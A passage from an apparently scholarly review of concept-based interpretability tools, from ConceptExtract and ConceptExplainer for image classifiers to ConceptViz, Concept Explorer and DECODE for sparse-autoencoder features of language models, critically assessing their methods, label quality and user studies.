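Zhao and colleagues tested the labelling method on types of obstacle that were already labelled in the dataset. They measured precision, the share of the detector's highest-scoring patches that contain the concept. All the versions in which a user chose and cropped the examples did better than an ordinary active learning baseline, which labelled the patches it was least sure about. Starting with ten positive and ten negative examples, and adding four of each in three more rounds, worked better than starting with fewer.

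The method works better for some concepts than for others. For "standard objects", about 3% of the data was enough for 80% precision among the top 100 patches. For "bobby cars", a type of toy car, precision fell below 50% beyond the top 50 patches even when the detector learned from all the data.

The network's activations were the main limit on detector precision. When Zhao and colleagues replaced DenseNet-FCN's activations with those of VGG-16, a general image classifier, precision among the top 50 rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for toy cars and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. DenseNet-FCN had learned only to distinguish obstacles from road and background, a task that hardly requires representing dogs and toy cars differently. A user who can't train a good detector may therefore have found that the network does not separate the concept from others at that layer. But poor examples would cause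 the same failure, and the tool does not distinguish the two causes.

These are tests of a component. Zhao and colleagues do not say who did the labelling. Their baseline also differs in both the choice of patches and the cropping, so the result does not show which of them helped.

### One expert on a video call

The human evidence for ConceptExtract comes from an interview with one industry expert, who had more than 15 years' experience of computer vision research and had been heavily involved in developing software for autonomous driving. Zhao and colleagues explained the idea and walked the expert through the system in a remote video call. The expert saw great potential for collecting similar edge cases, such as objects under shadows, where the network often fails. Zhao and colleagues also report that the collected concepts are a good way to group such cases, reason about them and choose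 a remedy.

Zhao and colleagues do not report that the expert operated the tool, defined a concept or found a fault with it. The session is therefore weaker evidence than an expert case study. It shows that someone who knows the problem well found the idea promising after its inventors demonstrated it. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary and say they do not know which parts of the interface help most, or whether a different layout would lead users to choose other patches.

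### Whether people name the same concepts

A concept in ConceptExtract depends on the person who defined it. If two engineers each trained a detector for "shadow", the detectors might retrieve different patches, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare users. The closest evidence comes from *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), in which five people sorted and named what a bird classifier responds to.

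To make the task manageable for a person, the researchers first trained a small add-on network for each of 12 species, which reduced the classifier's 4,096 features to five with almost the same accuracy. For each photograph, they kept the features, usually two or three, that together supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species, and drew a heat map of where each one responded. The five annotators then sorted these heat maps into groups, named the groups, and left out any heat map that made no sense to them.

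The five annotators largely agreed on which heat maps had a meaning. For most heat maps, either all five assigned a name or none did. In most species, they left 20% to 40% of the heat maps unnamed, often because the heat map fell on the edge of the picture or on unclear background.

The annotators also sorted the heat maps in similar ways. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched the groups of each pair of annotators and counted the heat maps that fell into matching groups. Agreement was 78% when each group could match only one other, and 91% when one annotator's group could match several of another's, as when one has a single group for "wing" and the other separates open wings from closed ones.

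The names matched less often. Only 57% of matched heat maps had names with the same meaning, such as "beak" and "nose", or about 98% if one name could cover part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". Exact matches ranged from 30% for the green-tailed towhee to 98% for the red-winged blackbird. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that word labels "should not be trusted" to mean the same thing to different people. People in Ghorbani and colleagues' test of ACE also agreed much better on which images belong together than on a word for them.

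The names matter because they make up the explanation a reader sees. With one annotator's labels, the single word "eye" was the explanation for over 88% of the black-capped vireo predictions. Another person might have called the same heat maps "head", and an engineer reading that would worry less that the classifier relies on too small a part of the bird.

The features did not match the annotators' concepts one to one either. On average, only about half of a feature's named heat maps belonged to its most common concept, so one feature often stood for several concepts, even after the reduction to five features.

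The percentages are rough because they come from five annotators and one set of birds. They suggest that two ConceptExtract users would collect similar patches for a concept that is easy to see, but that a colleague who reuses a saved concept should check its example patches rather than rely on its name.

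## ConceptExplainer: concepts shared between classes

ConceptExtract users define concepts one at a time, which suits engineers who already suspect a problem. ConceptExplainer extracts more than a thousand concepts automatically and helps people navigate them, mainly by linking concepts that several classes share. Huang and colleagues, who presented the tool at the visualisation conference IEEE VIS in October 2022, designed it for people without expertise in deep learning. They watched ten such people use it in sessions of nearly an hour and a half. The papers on Summit, NeuroCartography and ConceptExtract report no such sessions.

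### From photographs to 1,211 concepts

The tool combines ACE with TCAV to examine GoogLeNet. Using ACE's usual settings of 50 photographs per class and three segment sizes, it records each segment's activations at the middle layer mixed4c. It then sorts each class's segments into ten clusters, which average 725 segments each and serve as candidate concepts.

TCAV then filters the candidates with its usual significance test. The paper prints the threshold as p > 0.01, presumably a typo for p < 0.01. The tool trains only 20 vectors per concept, far fewer than Kim and colleagues did, so the test is more likely to reject a concept with a small effect.

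Huang and colleagues obtained 1,211 concepts from 143 randomly chosen classes. Ten candidates per class would make 1,430, so the filter seems to have removed about 15% of them. It removes concepts that make no consistent difference to the class's score, but it does not check whether a person can recognise anything in the rest.

ACE works on one class at a time, so it can find the same thing again and again. A snowy background may turn up among the concepts for huskies and once more among those for wolves. To bring such concepts together, the tool clusters the concepts themselves, across all the classes. The user can set the number of clusters. By default, the tool picks the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For a single concept, the score is

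s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the concept's average distance from the others in its cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, s is 0.6. If a is 5 and b is 4, s is −0.2, a sign that the concept would fit better in the other cluster. Averaging s over all the concepts gives the score for that number of clusters.

ConceptExplainer treats two concepts as similar if they share a cluster and as unrelated otherwise. Suppose four concepts lie on a line at 0, 4, 6 and 10. The best division into two clusters pairs 0 with 4 and 6 with 10, so the tool would show no link between the concepts at 4 and 6, even though they are the closest pair. A missing link between two classes is therefore weak evidence that they have nothing in common.

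### The map, the cards and the matrix

The right side of the screen shows the concepts as a map of hexagonal tiles, one for each concept. Similar concepts lie near one another, dark borders separate the clusters, and darker colours mark more influential concepts. In an early prototype, Huang and colleagues drew the concepts as points on a two-dimensional projection, but the points overlapped and the clusters would have been hard for users to select. The tiles solve this by spreading the concepts evenly over the panel. But because the map has no gaps, it doesn't show whether two neighbouring tiles are close or far apart in the original space.

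Clicking a cluster lists its concepts in order of their TCAV scores, which are labeled "influence" in the tool. Clicking a concept shows its image patches. The concepts have no names, but users can type their own notes on a cluster.

The left side of ConceptExplainer is for finding classes. It has a chart of the network's accuracy, a t-SNE map that groups similar classes into circles, and a confusion matrix for the classes the user selects. Clicking a cell of the matrix shows the photographs counted in it.

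In the centre, each selected class has a card that shows its concepts as dots, placed from left to right by score. Each row of dots corresponds to one cluster, and the same row runs across all the cards, with lines joining its dots. If the user selects several vehicles and one row has dots on most of the cards, the vehicles probably share a concept, such as windows.

Opening a card shows the class's concepts, ranked by score, with five example patches each. A matrix beside them has a row for each concept and a column for each photograph. Each cell's colour shows the concept's influence on that photograph, measured by the sensitivity S from TCAV. A tick or a cross above each column shows whether the network classified the photograph correctly. Clicking a column opens the photograph, where the user can outline the patches that belong to each concept.

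### Stripes on zebras and lionfish

Huang and colleagues illustrate the tool with three scenarios about an invented user, Michael, who is not an expert in AI. In one, he opens a cluster of influential concepts and notices that the top two, from "zebra" and "lionfish", both look like stripes. He loads the two classes, and the lines between their cards mostly join striped patterns. The three most influential zebra concepts are stripes, while the less influential ones show noise, desert or grassland. He also finds a photograph of zebras that the network misclassified as llamas, in which the zebras are very small and most of the picture is grass and sky.

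Michael concludes that GoogLeNet recognises both animals by their stripes. Summit gives this some support, since Hohman and colleagues found channels for stripes and quills in the lionfish graph of the same network. But the line between the cards shows only that the two sets of patches produce similar activations halfway through the network. As Dreyer and colleagues pointed out, a network may still use the two kinds of stripes for different purposes. One could test this by training a concept vector on the zebra patches alone and computing its TCAV score for "lionfish".

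### The ten-person study

The participants were nine computer science graduate students at Arizona State University and one analyst with two years' experience at a data company. None were experts in deep learning, and none had heard of concept-based explanations or used ImageNet or GoogLeNet. But most of them read charts and technical material for their work, so a hospital manager or a journalist would probably have found the tool harder to use.

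Each session began with a short introduction to TCAV and ACE, a tour of the interface and a practice task. The participants then did three tasks while thinking aloud, and summed up their answers at the end of each.

| Task | Classes | What participants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| One class at a time | One with accuracy above 0.9 (zebra, tench or lionfish) and one with accuracy of about 0.1 to 0.3 (tiger cat, Appenzeller or seashore) | Say which concepts they could understand, which they could not and why; judge whether the influences made sense; pick out interesting photographs |
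| Two similar classes | Tiger cat and tiger, Eskimo dog and Siberian husky, or police van and ambulance | Find the concepts the classes share and those that set them apart |
| A group of seven | Fire engine, police van, school bus, jeep, cab, ambulance and beach wagon | Find the common concepts, and say what the network has and has not learned about vehicles |

After the tasks, the participants explored the network freely for at least ten minutes. The researchers had a suggestion ready for anyone who got stuck, but only one person asked for it. Participants then completed a questionnaire on a seven-point scale. Sessions lasted 86 minutes on average.

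Nine of the ten participants gave the tool one of the top two marks for being easy to learn, nine for being easy to understand, and six for being easy to use. Participants liked the hexagonal map, and several used it to look up similar concepts and check their interpretation of a concept they had found. Others described the shared concepts they saw, such as "white-fur stuff" for the two dogs, or the tyres and windows common to police vans and ambulances.

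Huang and colleagues call the study rigorous, but it had no comparison tool. They did not measure how many answers were correct, and most questions had no answer key. A researcher in the room listened to check that participants understood the tasks and the interface. A participant who says that police vans and ambulances share windows is describing the display accurately, but the study can't show whether the network relies on windows.

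Ratings are a poor substitute for such a measure. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), 96 people practised a task with an AI agent and then answered a survey. One group received explanations they could act on, another received empty ones, and a third received none. The groups' average ratings of the practice, the agent and its explanations did not differ significantly. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that people may be about as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they can act on.

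*VisionLogic* (2025) describes a test that would suit ConceptExplainer better. Participants study 5, 10 and then 15 photographs with explanations and the network's answers. They then predict the network's answers on seven new photographs, without explanations. Running the test with several explanation methods, including ACE, shows which one helps people learn the most about the network.

Ten participants is also a small sample for this field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 121 user studies, found sample sizes from 3 to 680 people, with an average of about 95.

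The choice of classes matters as much as the number of people. Zebra, lionfish, tiger cat, tiger and the seven vehicles all appear in Michael's scenarios too, so the researchers already knew these classes had something to show. The tasks tested whether people could read a promising part of the display once the researchers had pointed them to it. Only the free exploration required people to find a promising part themselves among 143 classes, and the paper reports little about what they discovered.

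### Concepts that made no sense

Participants understood most concepts at a glance, but some had no visible common theme. These sometimes halted the analysis because participants kept looking for a meaning that may not have existed. Huang and colleagues attribute the unclear concepts to the automatic extraction and see no easy way around the problem. The first task asked every participant to sort concepts into comprehensible and incomprehensible ones, but the paper doesn't report how many fell into each group.

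Ghorbani and colleagues had reported that meaningless concepts were rare in ACE's output and never among a class's five most important, across 100 classes. Several differences may explain why ConceptExplainer's users ran into them:

- **The length of the list.** ConceptExplainer shows all the concepts that pass the filter, about eight per class, including those with middling and negative scores.
- **The clustering.** ACE begins with 25 clusters per class, keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each, and drops clusters that come from only a few photographs. ConceptExplainer makes ten clusters, and its paper mentions no such trimming. If a class's photographs contain more than ten kinds of thing, some clusters have to mix them.
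- **The layer.** Ghorbani and colleagues used a late layer of their network because earlier ones are better at grouping colours and textures than objects. ConceptExplainer uses a middle layer.
- **The classes.** Half of the first task concerned classes that GoogLeNet recognises badly. In one of the scenarios, Michael scans the concepts for "tiger cat" and finds that many look like random patches.

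Michael infers from those patches that GoogLeNet has not learned a sensible concept of a tiger cat. That may be right, but clustering too coarsely would produce equally jumbled patches even if the network represented tiger cats well. Pictures with similar activations also do not always look alike to people. A user cannot tell which of these explanations applies to a concept that looks meaningless.

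Other automatic methods have this problem to varying degrees. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) repeated the intruder test on another method with 30 people, who found the odd one out 88% of the time, a lower rate than for ACE. They agreed least about the concepts for dog breeds, because they could not agree on which animal the patches showed. *ConEx* (2026) describes a direct test of intelligibility, in which 58 participants judge whether they recognise each concept and give a short description only if they do.

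Huang, who was first author on ConceptExplainer, later worked with He and colleagues on *InterVLS* (2023). They write that most concepts lack interpretability, and they start from words instead of clusters. For each of 584 words, such as "trouser" or "helmet", their system finds the part of a photograph that best fits the word and scores the fit. It then trains a simple linear model to imitate the target network's outputs from those scores alone. Each concept therefore has a name and a place in the picture, and the model's weights show how much it counts. For the class "person", the largest weights were for trouser (1.2), hair (1.1) and helmet (0.95).

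These weights belong to the imitation, which does not always match the real network. On sofas, its average precision, a measure of accuracy, was 17 points lower than the real network's, so its weights there may not reliably show what the real network uses. The method also can't find a concept that is missing from its list of words, a limitation that ACE was meant to remove. The researchers withdrew the paper in 2024 after reworking it into *InFiConD* (2024), which keeps both the concepts described in words and the linear models.

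### Questions the tool could not answer

Three participants found some results counterintuitive, and the tool gave them no way to ask why. One, comparing vehicles, wondered why every concept had a negative influence on photographs of cabs that the network classified correctly. Another, studying tiger cats, saw photographs that the network misclassified even though they had strongly positive influences.

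Both can happen because of how the score is defined. The sensitivity S measures the effect of a small further step towards a concept, not how much the concept contributed to the class score, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a cab scores 12 for "cab" and 8 for the runner-up. If a small step towards any of the cab concepts would lower the cab score by 0.1, the whole column is negative, but "cab" is still well ahead. Similarly, a small step towards any of the concepts can raise the "tiger cat" score while it remains below the "tiger" score. The word "influence" makes it easy to misread the cells as contributions, and a short explanation beside the matrix might have prevented some of the confusion.

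The third participant asked why the letters of "police" counted against police vans. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that the same lettering counted in favour of the class, but they used a different network and a later layer. On the activation atlas of mixed4c, the layer that ConceptExplainer uses, icons resembling text supported classes such as "menu" and "book jacket". Lettering at that layer may therefore count towards printed matter and against vehicles. The cluster may also have contained more than letters. Painting over the lettering in some images of police vans and measuring the change in the class score would show whether the lettering counts against the class.

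Four of the ten participants had trouble matching a concept to its place in a photograph. The matrix may have made this harder, because TCAV gives a number for every pair of concept and photograph, whether or not the photograph contains the concept. A user who sees a strongly coloured cell may look for a patch that isn't there. Two participants asked for a way to compare concepts side by side.

Participants used the single-image view more than Huang and colleagues had expected. During the free exploration, several flicked through a class's photographs to get a rough idea of what the class contained before turning to its concepts. This browsing, which the researchers had not designed the tool for, suggests that people wanted to see the evidence before they trusted a summary of it. It also led to the study's most concrete discovery.

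### Tigers labelled as tiger cats

A tiger cat is a striped domestic cat, but some ImageNet photographs with that label show tigers. Two participants noticed this without being asked to look for labelling errors. One saw tigers among the photographs. The other wondered why a concept for "tiger cat" showed tiger stripes, then opened the photographs and found the tigers.

These observations are better evidence than the usability ratings, because anyone can check them against the photographs. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) and *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which describe other ways of exploring networks, report the same fault.

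The tasks steered people towards this discovery. "Tiger cat" was one of three possible low-accuracy classes in the first task, and "tiger cat and tiger" was one of three possible pairs in the second. Participants who had studied tiger cats in the first task could not be given that pair. If every option was equally likely, each participant had a 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 chance of studying the class, so about five or six of the ten would have done so. In one of the paper's scenarios, Michael makes the same discovery when he clicks on 11 "tiger cats" that the network had classified as tigers and all of them look like tigers to him.

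The participant who could not understand why the network misclassified some tiger cats despite their positive influences may have run into the same fault. If a photograph shows a tiger but is labeled "tiger cat", the tool marks the answer "tiger" as an error. The paper does not specify which photographs this participant was looking at.

It is less clear how much the concepts helped. Huang and colleagues write that participants found the fault using only the view of single photographs. The participant who saw the tigers directly could have done so with a folder of misclassified photographs and no concepts. The other started from a concept that looked out of place, which is closer to the tool's purpose. A comparison group given only the confusion matrix and the photographs would have shown whether the concepts made the fault easier to find.

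### Three sessions with experts

Huang and colleagues also held pair-analysis sessions and interviews with three doctoral students, each with at least three years' experience of AI research, to learn how the tool might serve experts and what they would want added. All three found the tool easy to understand once someone had explained the concept method and walked them through the interface. Huang and colleagues report no discovery about GoogLeNet from these sessions.

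The main suggestion was to show the network's architecture next to the concepts. ConceptExplainer reads its concepts from a single layer, so a developer can see that "tiger" and "tiger cat" share stripes, but not which channels represent the stripes or where in the network the two classes separate. Summit shows channels and connections for the same network, but users must work out the concepts from pictures of single channels. Combining the two displays could help a developer trace a confusion between similar classes to a particular part of the network. One expert also wanted the tool to highlight the concepts that distinguish classes, since its rows and lines emphasise what classes share. Huang and colleagues plan to explore the combined display, but they expect it would not suit non-experts, the people they built the tool for.

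## ConceptViz and Concept Explorer: searching the features of language models

ConceptExplainer's users had 1,211 concepts to search. People who study language models face far more, because the usual method, the sparse autoencoder, divides a single layer into tens of thousands of features. ConceptViz lets a user type in a concept and look for matching features, while Concept Explorer arranges the features on maps for browsing. Both tools search short text labels that a language model wrote for the features, so a wrong label can mislead a user at the first step.

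### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it represents every token as an activation vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many are high for several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars.

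A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list in two steps. Its encoder gives every feature a strength:

*z* = f(*Ex* + *e*)

Here *x* is the activation vector, *E* is a table of weights with one row per feature, *e* is a list of offsets, and f usually replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the strengths:

*x*′ = *Dz* + *d*

*D* holds one direction per feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results, and then adds the offsets *d*. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to bring *x*′ as close to *x* as possible, without changing the language model.

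Training also enforces sparsity, because otherwise the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to mean anything. Some training methods penalize the total strength of the features. Others keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. For example, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on a model that uses 768 numbers per token, and allowed only eight features to be active at once.

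Suppose, for example, that the activation vector has two numbers, only one feature may be active, and the three features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and there are no offsets. For the vector (1.2, 1.6), the strengths are 1.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.0 for C. The autoencoder keeps C, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the original exactly. A and B together could also rebuild the vector, but that would take two features. If vectors like this are common in the training text, training will tend to produce a feature like C. For (1.2, 1.0), C would again be strongest, but the decoder would return about (0.91, 1.22), so some information would be lost.

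### Labels written by another model

The directions that training produces, called features, have no names. To name them, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record which passages activate each feature, and ask a second language model what the passages have in common. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. In one, the second model is given the five passages with the highest activations, as lists of tokens and their activation values, and completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". In the other, it is given 20 passages with the activating tokens marked and describes the pattern.

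Many of these labels are on Neuronpedia, a public website where each feature has a page showing its label and the passages that activate it. Visitors can search the labels, test a feature on their own text and use it to change what the model writes. For the Gemma 2 features, the site used about 37,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the labels. The passages contain about 4.7 million tokens in total, so a feature that is active on one token in a million would have only about five examples.

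Gemma-2-2b has too many features for anyone to read every page. With 16,384 features in each of its 26 layers, there are about 426,000 to read, and other published autoencoders for the model have about 65,000 per layer, or 1.7 million in all. In *DECODE*, a tool for checking labels, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that experts needed between half a minute and just over a minute per decision. At one minute per feature, a single layer of 16,384 would take 273 hours. They report that researchers who inspect features by hand typically read about a hundred.

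### Typing in a concept with ConceptViz

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), developed at Zhejiang University, uses the 26 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b that have 16,384 features each. The user types a concept, and the tool converts this query and every feature label into lists of 3,072 numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the query's list with those of all the labels. If the query is ambiguous, such as "interest", which can mean a hobby or a bank rate, GPT-4o suggests a clearer wording.

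The tool next recommends an autoencoder, and so a layer. It takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 best-matching features from all layers, ranks the autoencoders by how many of these features each one supplies, and averages the three ranks. In this invented example, layer 11 comes out ahead although layer 4 has more of the ten best matches:

| Autoencoder | Rank in top 10 | Rank in top 100 | Rank in top 1,000 | Average |
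|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Layer 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |

The rank is higher for layers with many matching labels, which may not be the layers that represent the concept best. A layer with ten near-duplicate features for plants would rank above a layer with one precise feature.

After choosing a layer, the user explores a UMAP map of its features' labels. The map shows hexagonal bins instead of thousands of overlapping dots, and a red pin marks the query. The tool groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on the zoom level, and names each cluster by its most typical words. Features with similar labels lie close together, even if they play different roles in the model.

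Clicking a feature opens a chart for checking its label. The tool samples passages at different activation strengths and ranks them twice, by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to the label. If the label fits, the two rankings roughly agree. A passage with high activation and low similarity suggests that the label leaves something out, while one with low activation and high similarity suggests that the label is too broad. The user can also type a sentence and see how strongly each token activates the feature.

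The last step is steering. While the model writes, the tool adds the feature's direction to the activations of the layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction

A positive strength pushes the model towards whatever the feature represents, and a negative strength pushes it away. The user compares the texts the model writes at several strengths. Summit and ConceptExplainer did not include this kind of test.

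### The "plant" feature, from query to steering

Li and colleagues describe two usage scenarios carried out by two people they call domain experts, but do not say who these people were or whether they belonged to the team.

In the first scenario, the user typed "plant" and accepted a longer wording that added cultivation and agriculture. The best matches were mostly in the early layers, and the user chose the fourth. On the map, the user zoomed from a region about science to clusters about food, and then to one about the environment. That cluster contained feature 983, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics".

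Feature 983 makes the model more likely to produce words such as "plant", "plants" and "planted". Most passages also fitted the label. The user opened one that had high activation but low similarity and found that "plant" meant a factory. The user suspected that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant" and only associates it with botany. More sentences containing the word supported this.

For the steering test, the user gave the model the opening "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". With the feature strengthened, the continuations were full of plants and botanical words. Without steering, the continuations were still about the garden but mentioned fewer plants. With the feature suppressed, they focused on the surroundings and emotions. The user concluded that feature 983 is linked to both the word "plant" and its botanical meaning.

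The factory passage is a real discovery about the label, and the user found it directly from the chart. The steering result adds less. A model already writing about a garden is unlikely to mention factories, so the test was unlikely to reveal the other meaning. An opening about the car industry would have been more informative, because assembly plants in the output would have suggested a feature for the word, while flowers would have suggested a feature for botany. The scenario also lacks a comparison with a random direction of the same strength.

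The second scenario began with "superhero" and led to feature 6610 in layer 11. It was highly active on superheroes' names, and strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite hero is" with names such as Dr. Strange. The user then looked for other features active on the same names and found one with no coherent theme. Another, feature 9638, was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey king of Chinese legend. The user concluded that 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises and 6610 represents heroes in general. The conclusion about 6610 holds only if that feature is active on Hercules, but Li and colleagues describe that test only for 9638.

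### Twelve students and "negative emotions"

Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, each had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent 20 minutes exploring a topic of their own, aiming to find and validate at least one feature. Finally, they completed a questionnaire and an interview.

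Average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for wanting to use the tool again. In the interviews, one participant said that the map sometimes didn't clearly separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and that steering sometimes took several attempts to reveal anything.

Li and colleagues report only participants' ratings and comments. Since all the participants did the same task, the researchers could have got firmer evidence by counting how many chose the same feature and checking whether it was active on new sentences about anger or grief. Many participants said they had come across unexpected feature behaviours, but Li and colleagues don't describe any. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ConceptViz works better than a search on Neuronpedia. The researchers acknowledge that the guided task was designed to show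 off the tool's main functions and may not resemble real research.

### Concept Explorer's nested maps

Users of ConceptViz have to start by naming a concept. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built Concept Explorer for people who want to see what features a model has without having a particular concept in mind. They had GPT5-mini label 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, using the 16 passages that activated each feature most. Like ConceptViz, the tool positions features by how similar their labels are.

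It uses HUMAP, a version of UMAP that maps the same collection at several levels of detail. HUMAP links each feature to its neighbours and simulates random walks along the links. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and the next level up shows only those. Repeating this produces maps with fewer and fewer features. Each landmark stands for a region of features on the level below, and the user can select it to see that region in detail. Large regions suggest common families of concepts.

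To find rare concepts, the user looks for points far from any dense group, landmarks with small regions, and labels unlike the others. In the punctuation family, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found features for the ends of sentences and one feature, which they call rare, that specialises in dashes and list markers. Dashes are common in text, so "rare" here refers to the feature's position on the map, not how often it is active. A badly worded label could also isolate a feature on the map.

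Another landmark, for symbols, represented 20 features. When the researchers redrew its region, it split into programming tokens, list separators, and placeholder markers such as empty double angle brackets. The last group may be an artifact of the labelling. The prompt for GPT5-mini put double angle brackets around each activating token, and some labels describe the brackets as if they were part of the text. The label of feature 9529, for example, mentions tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". A user who relied on the map could mistake the researchers' notation for a concept in the model.

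The features, categories and names in this example all come from Marcílio-Jr and Eler, who studied no other users and did not steer the model. The example shows that browsing the maps can turn up plausible families of features, but it does not test whether SmolLM2 uses those families.

### Starting from a list of concepts

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, doubt that mapping every feature is worthwhile, since many features are poor or have several meanings. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of either 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, or 1,683 concepts from eight academic subjects. For each concept, the tool searches the 65,000 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2b and retrieves those whose Neuronpedia labels are similar enough to the concept.

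The tool then shows the retrieved features as a UMAP map and as a ball mapper graph, which avoids flattening the space. Ball mapper draws balls of a fixed radius around some of the features until every feature lies in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. Suppose five features lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the radius is 1. Balls centred on 0, 2 and 8 contain {0, 1}, {1, 2, 3} and {8}. The graph joins the first two balls because both contain the feature at 1, and the third ball stays unconnected.

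In one example, three features for music albums shared a node. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP map distorted this. In another, a node with features for sugar, honey and bees linked food to animals. Yan and colleagues report that features for food and for electronic devices mix in early layers and separate in later ones. These are their own interpretations, and they had no other users test the tool. The graph also depends on a radius that the tool sets by default and the user can change.

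Searches for "fox", which was on the list as an animal, repeatedly returned features for Fox News because their labels matched the word. Yan and colleagues name the quality of the automatic labels as the main limitation of their work. They plan to have language models write explanations for the nodes of the graph.

### How labels go wrong

The passages that activate a feature most strongly do not represent everything it responds to. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose top passages are all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker activations concern international conflict in general. Another feature's top passages are about the Space Shuttle, but it also activates weakly on the verb in a sentence about someone being "shuttled" from a place. A label written from the top five passages would miss these weaker activations.

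A label can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, and a better label named the programming language Dart. A second feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but the word "Hates" in film titles activated it. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a similar problem on Neuronpedia. For a model trained only on Python code, the usual method gave labels such as "snippets of code", which fit almost everything, so the team wrote a new labelling method for that model.

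Boggust and colleagues tested how stable labels are by labeling the same feature from different samples of passages. The method that used 20 passages never produced the same label twice, and the method that used five produced identical labels 12.2% of the time. These figures overstate the problem because different wordings can mean the same thing, but a tool that searches labels by their wording will still place the feature differently when the wording changes.

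They propose a stricter format, in which a label specifies an exact string, the forms of a word, or a category such as "days of the week". To test it, they asked 24 AI experts at their institution to study labels for 12 features of GPT-2. For each label, a participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The researchers then ran the phrases through the model. Participants did at least as well with the strict format for nine of the 12 features.

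Extra detail in the ordinary labels misled people. One feature responded to phrases like "expected to", but its label added that the phrase indicates anticipation. One participant therefore thought that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly. The short format did worse for the days of the week, because people wrote single words and the feature needed a full sentence to activate. The study was small, but it checked people's understanding against the model itself, which the ConceptViz ratings did not.

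### Several features for one concept

A sparse autoencoder can also divide one concept between several features, sometimes with no sensible boundary. Kim and colleagues, who built DECODE to help researchers find such faults, describe two features in Gemma-2-9b. One was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Each feature's label was accurate by itself, and an expert noticed the fault only by comparing the passages that activated each feature and seeing that the first left out "state" for no reason. A user who searched for one concept and stopped at the best match would miss part of what the model represents.

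At least six of the features in Concept Explorer's family of symbols have labels about decorative marks for menus, lists or headings. Either the autoencoder has split one concept, or the labels are too vague to show how the features differ.

DECODE asks experts to judge pairs of similar features, then whether each label fits, and then why a label fails. A simple classifier learns from their decisions and extends them to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues tested DECODE with three researchers who had one to three years of interpretability experience. In three-hour sessions, each diagnosed all 16,384 features of one layer after making 138 to 168 decisions by hand.

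Between 45% and 51% of the features fell in the "well explained" category. Another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern in their passages, which is a fault of the autoencoder, not the label. These shares are rough because the classifier made most of the decisions. One of DECODE's authors then labelled 233 of the features more slowly as a reference, with help from a language model and without seeing the experts' decisions. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this reference, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common categories equally. The reference set contained many difficult features, so the classifier probably did better on the rest.

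The sessions also showed how a ready-made description affects judgement. One expert read the descriptions before the passages. For feature 10361 the description was "missing", and the expert rejected it after finding few passages that fitted. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, and the same thing happened with two more features. The two experts who read the passages first made no such reversals. ConceptViz users see the description first, because they search by it.

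Li and colleagues reply to doubts about labels by pointing to their tool's checks, which encourage users to confirm or challenge a label. The "plant" case supports them, since the user did find the factory passage. But the checks only help with features that the search has already returned. If a good feature for plants has a label about gardening tools, the user may never see it. In a related criticism, Kim and colleagues consider ConceptViz effective for targeted searches but unsuited to finding unknown faults in a large collection. They also note that Neuronpedia gives little guidance on which features to inspect.

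### What a steering test can confirm

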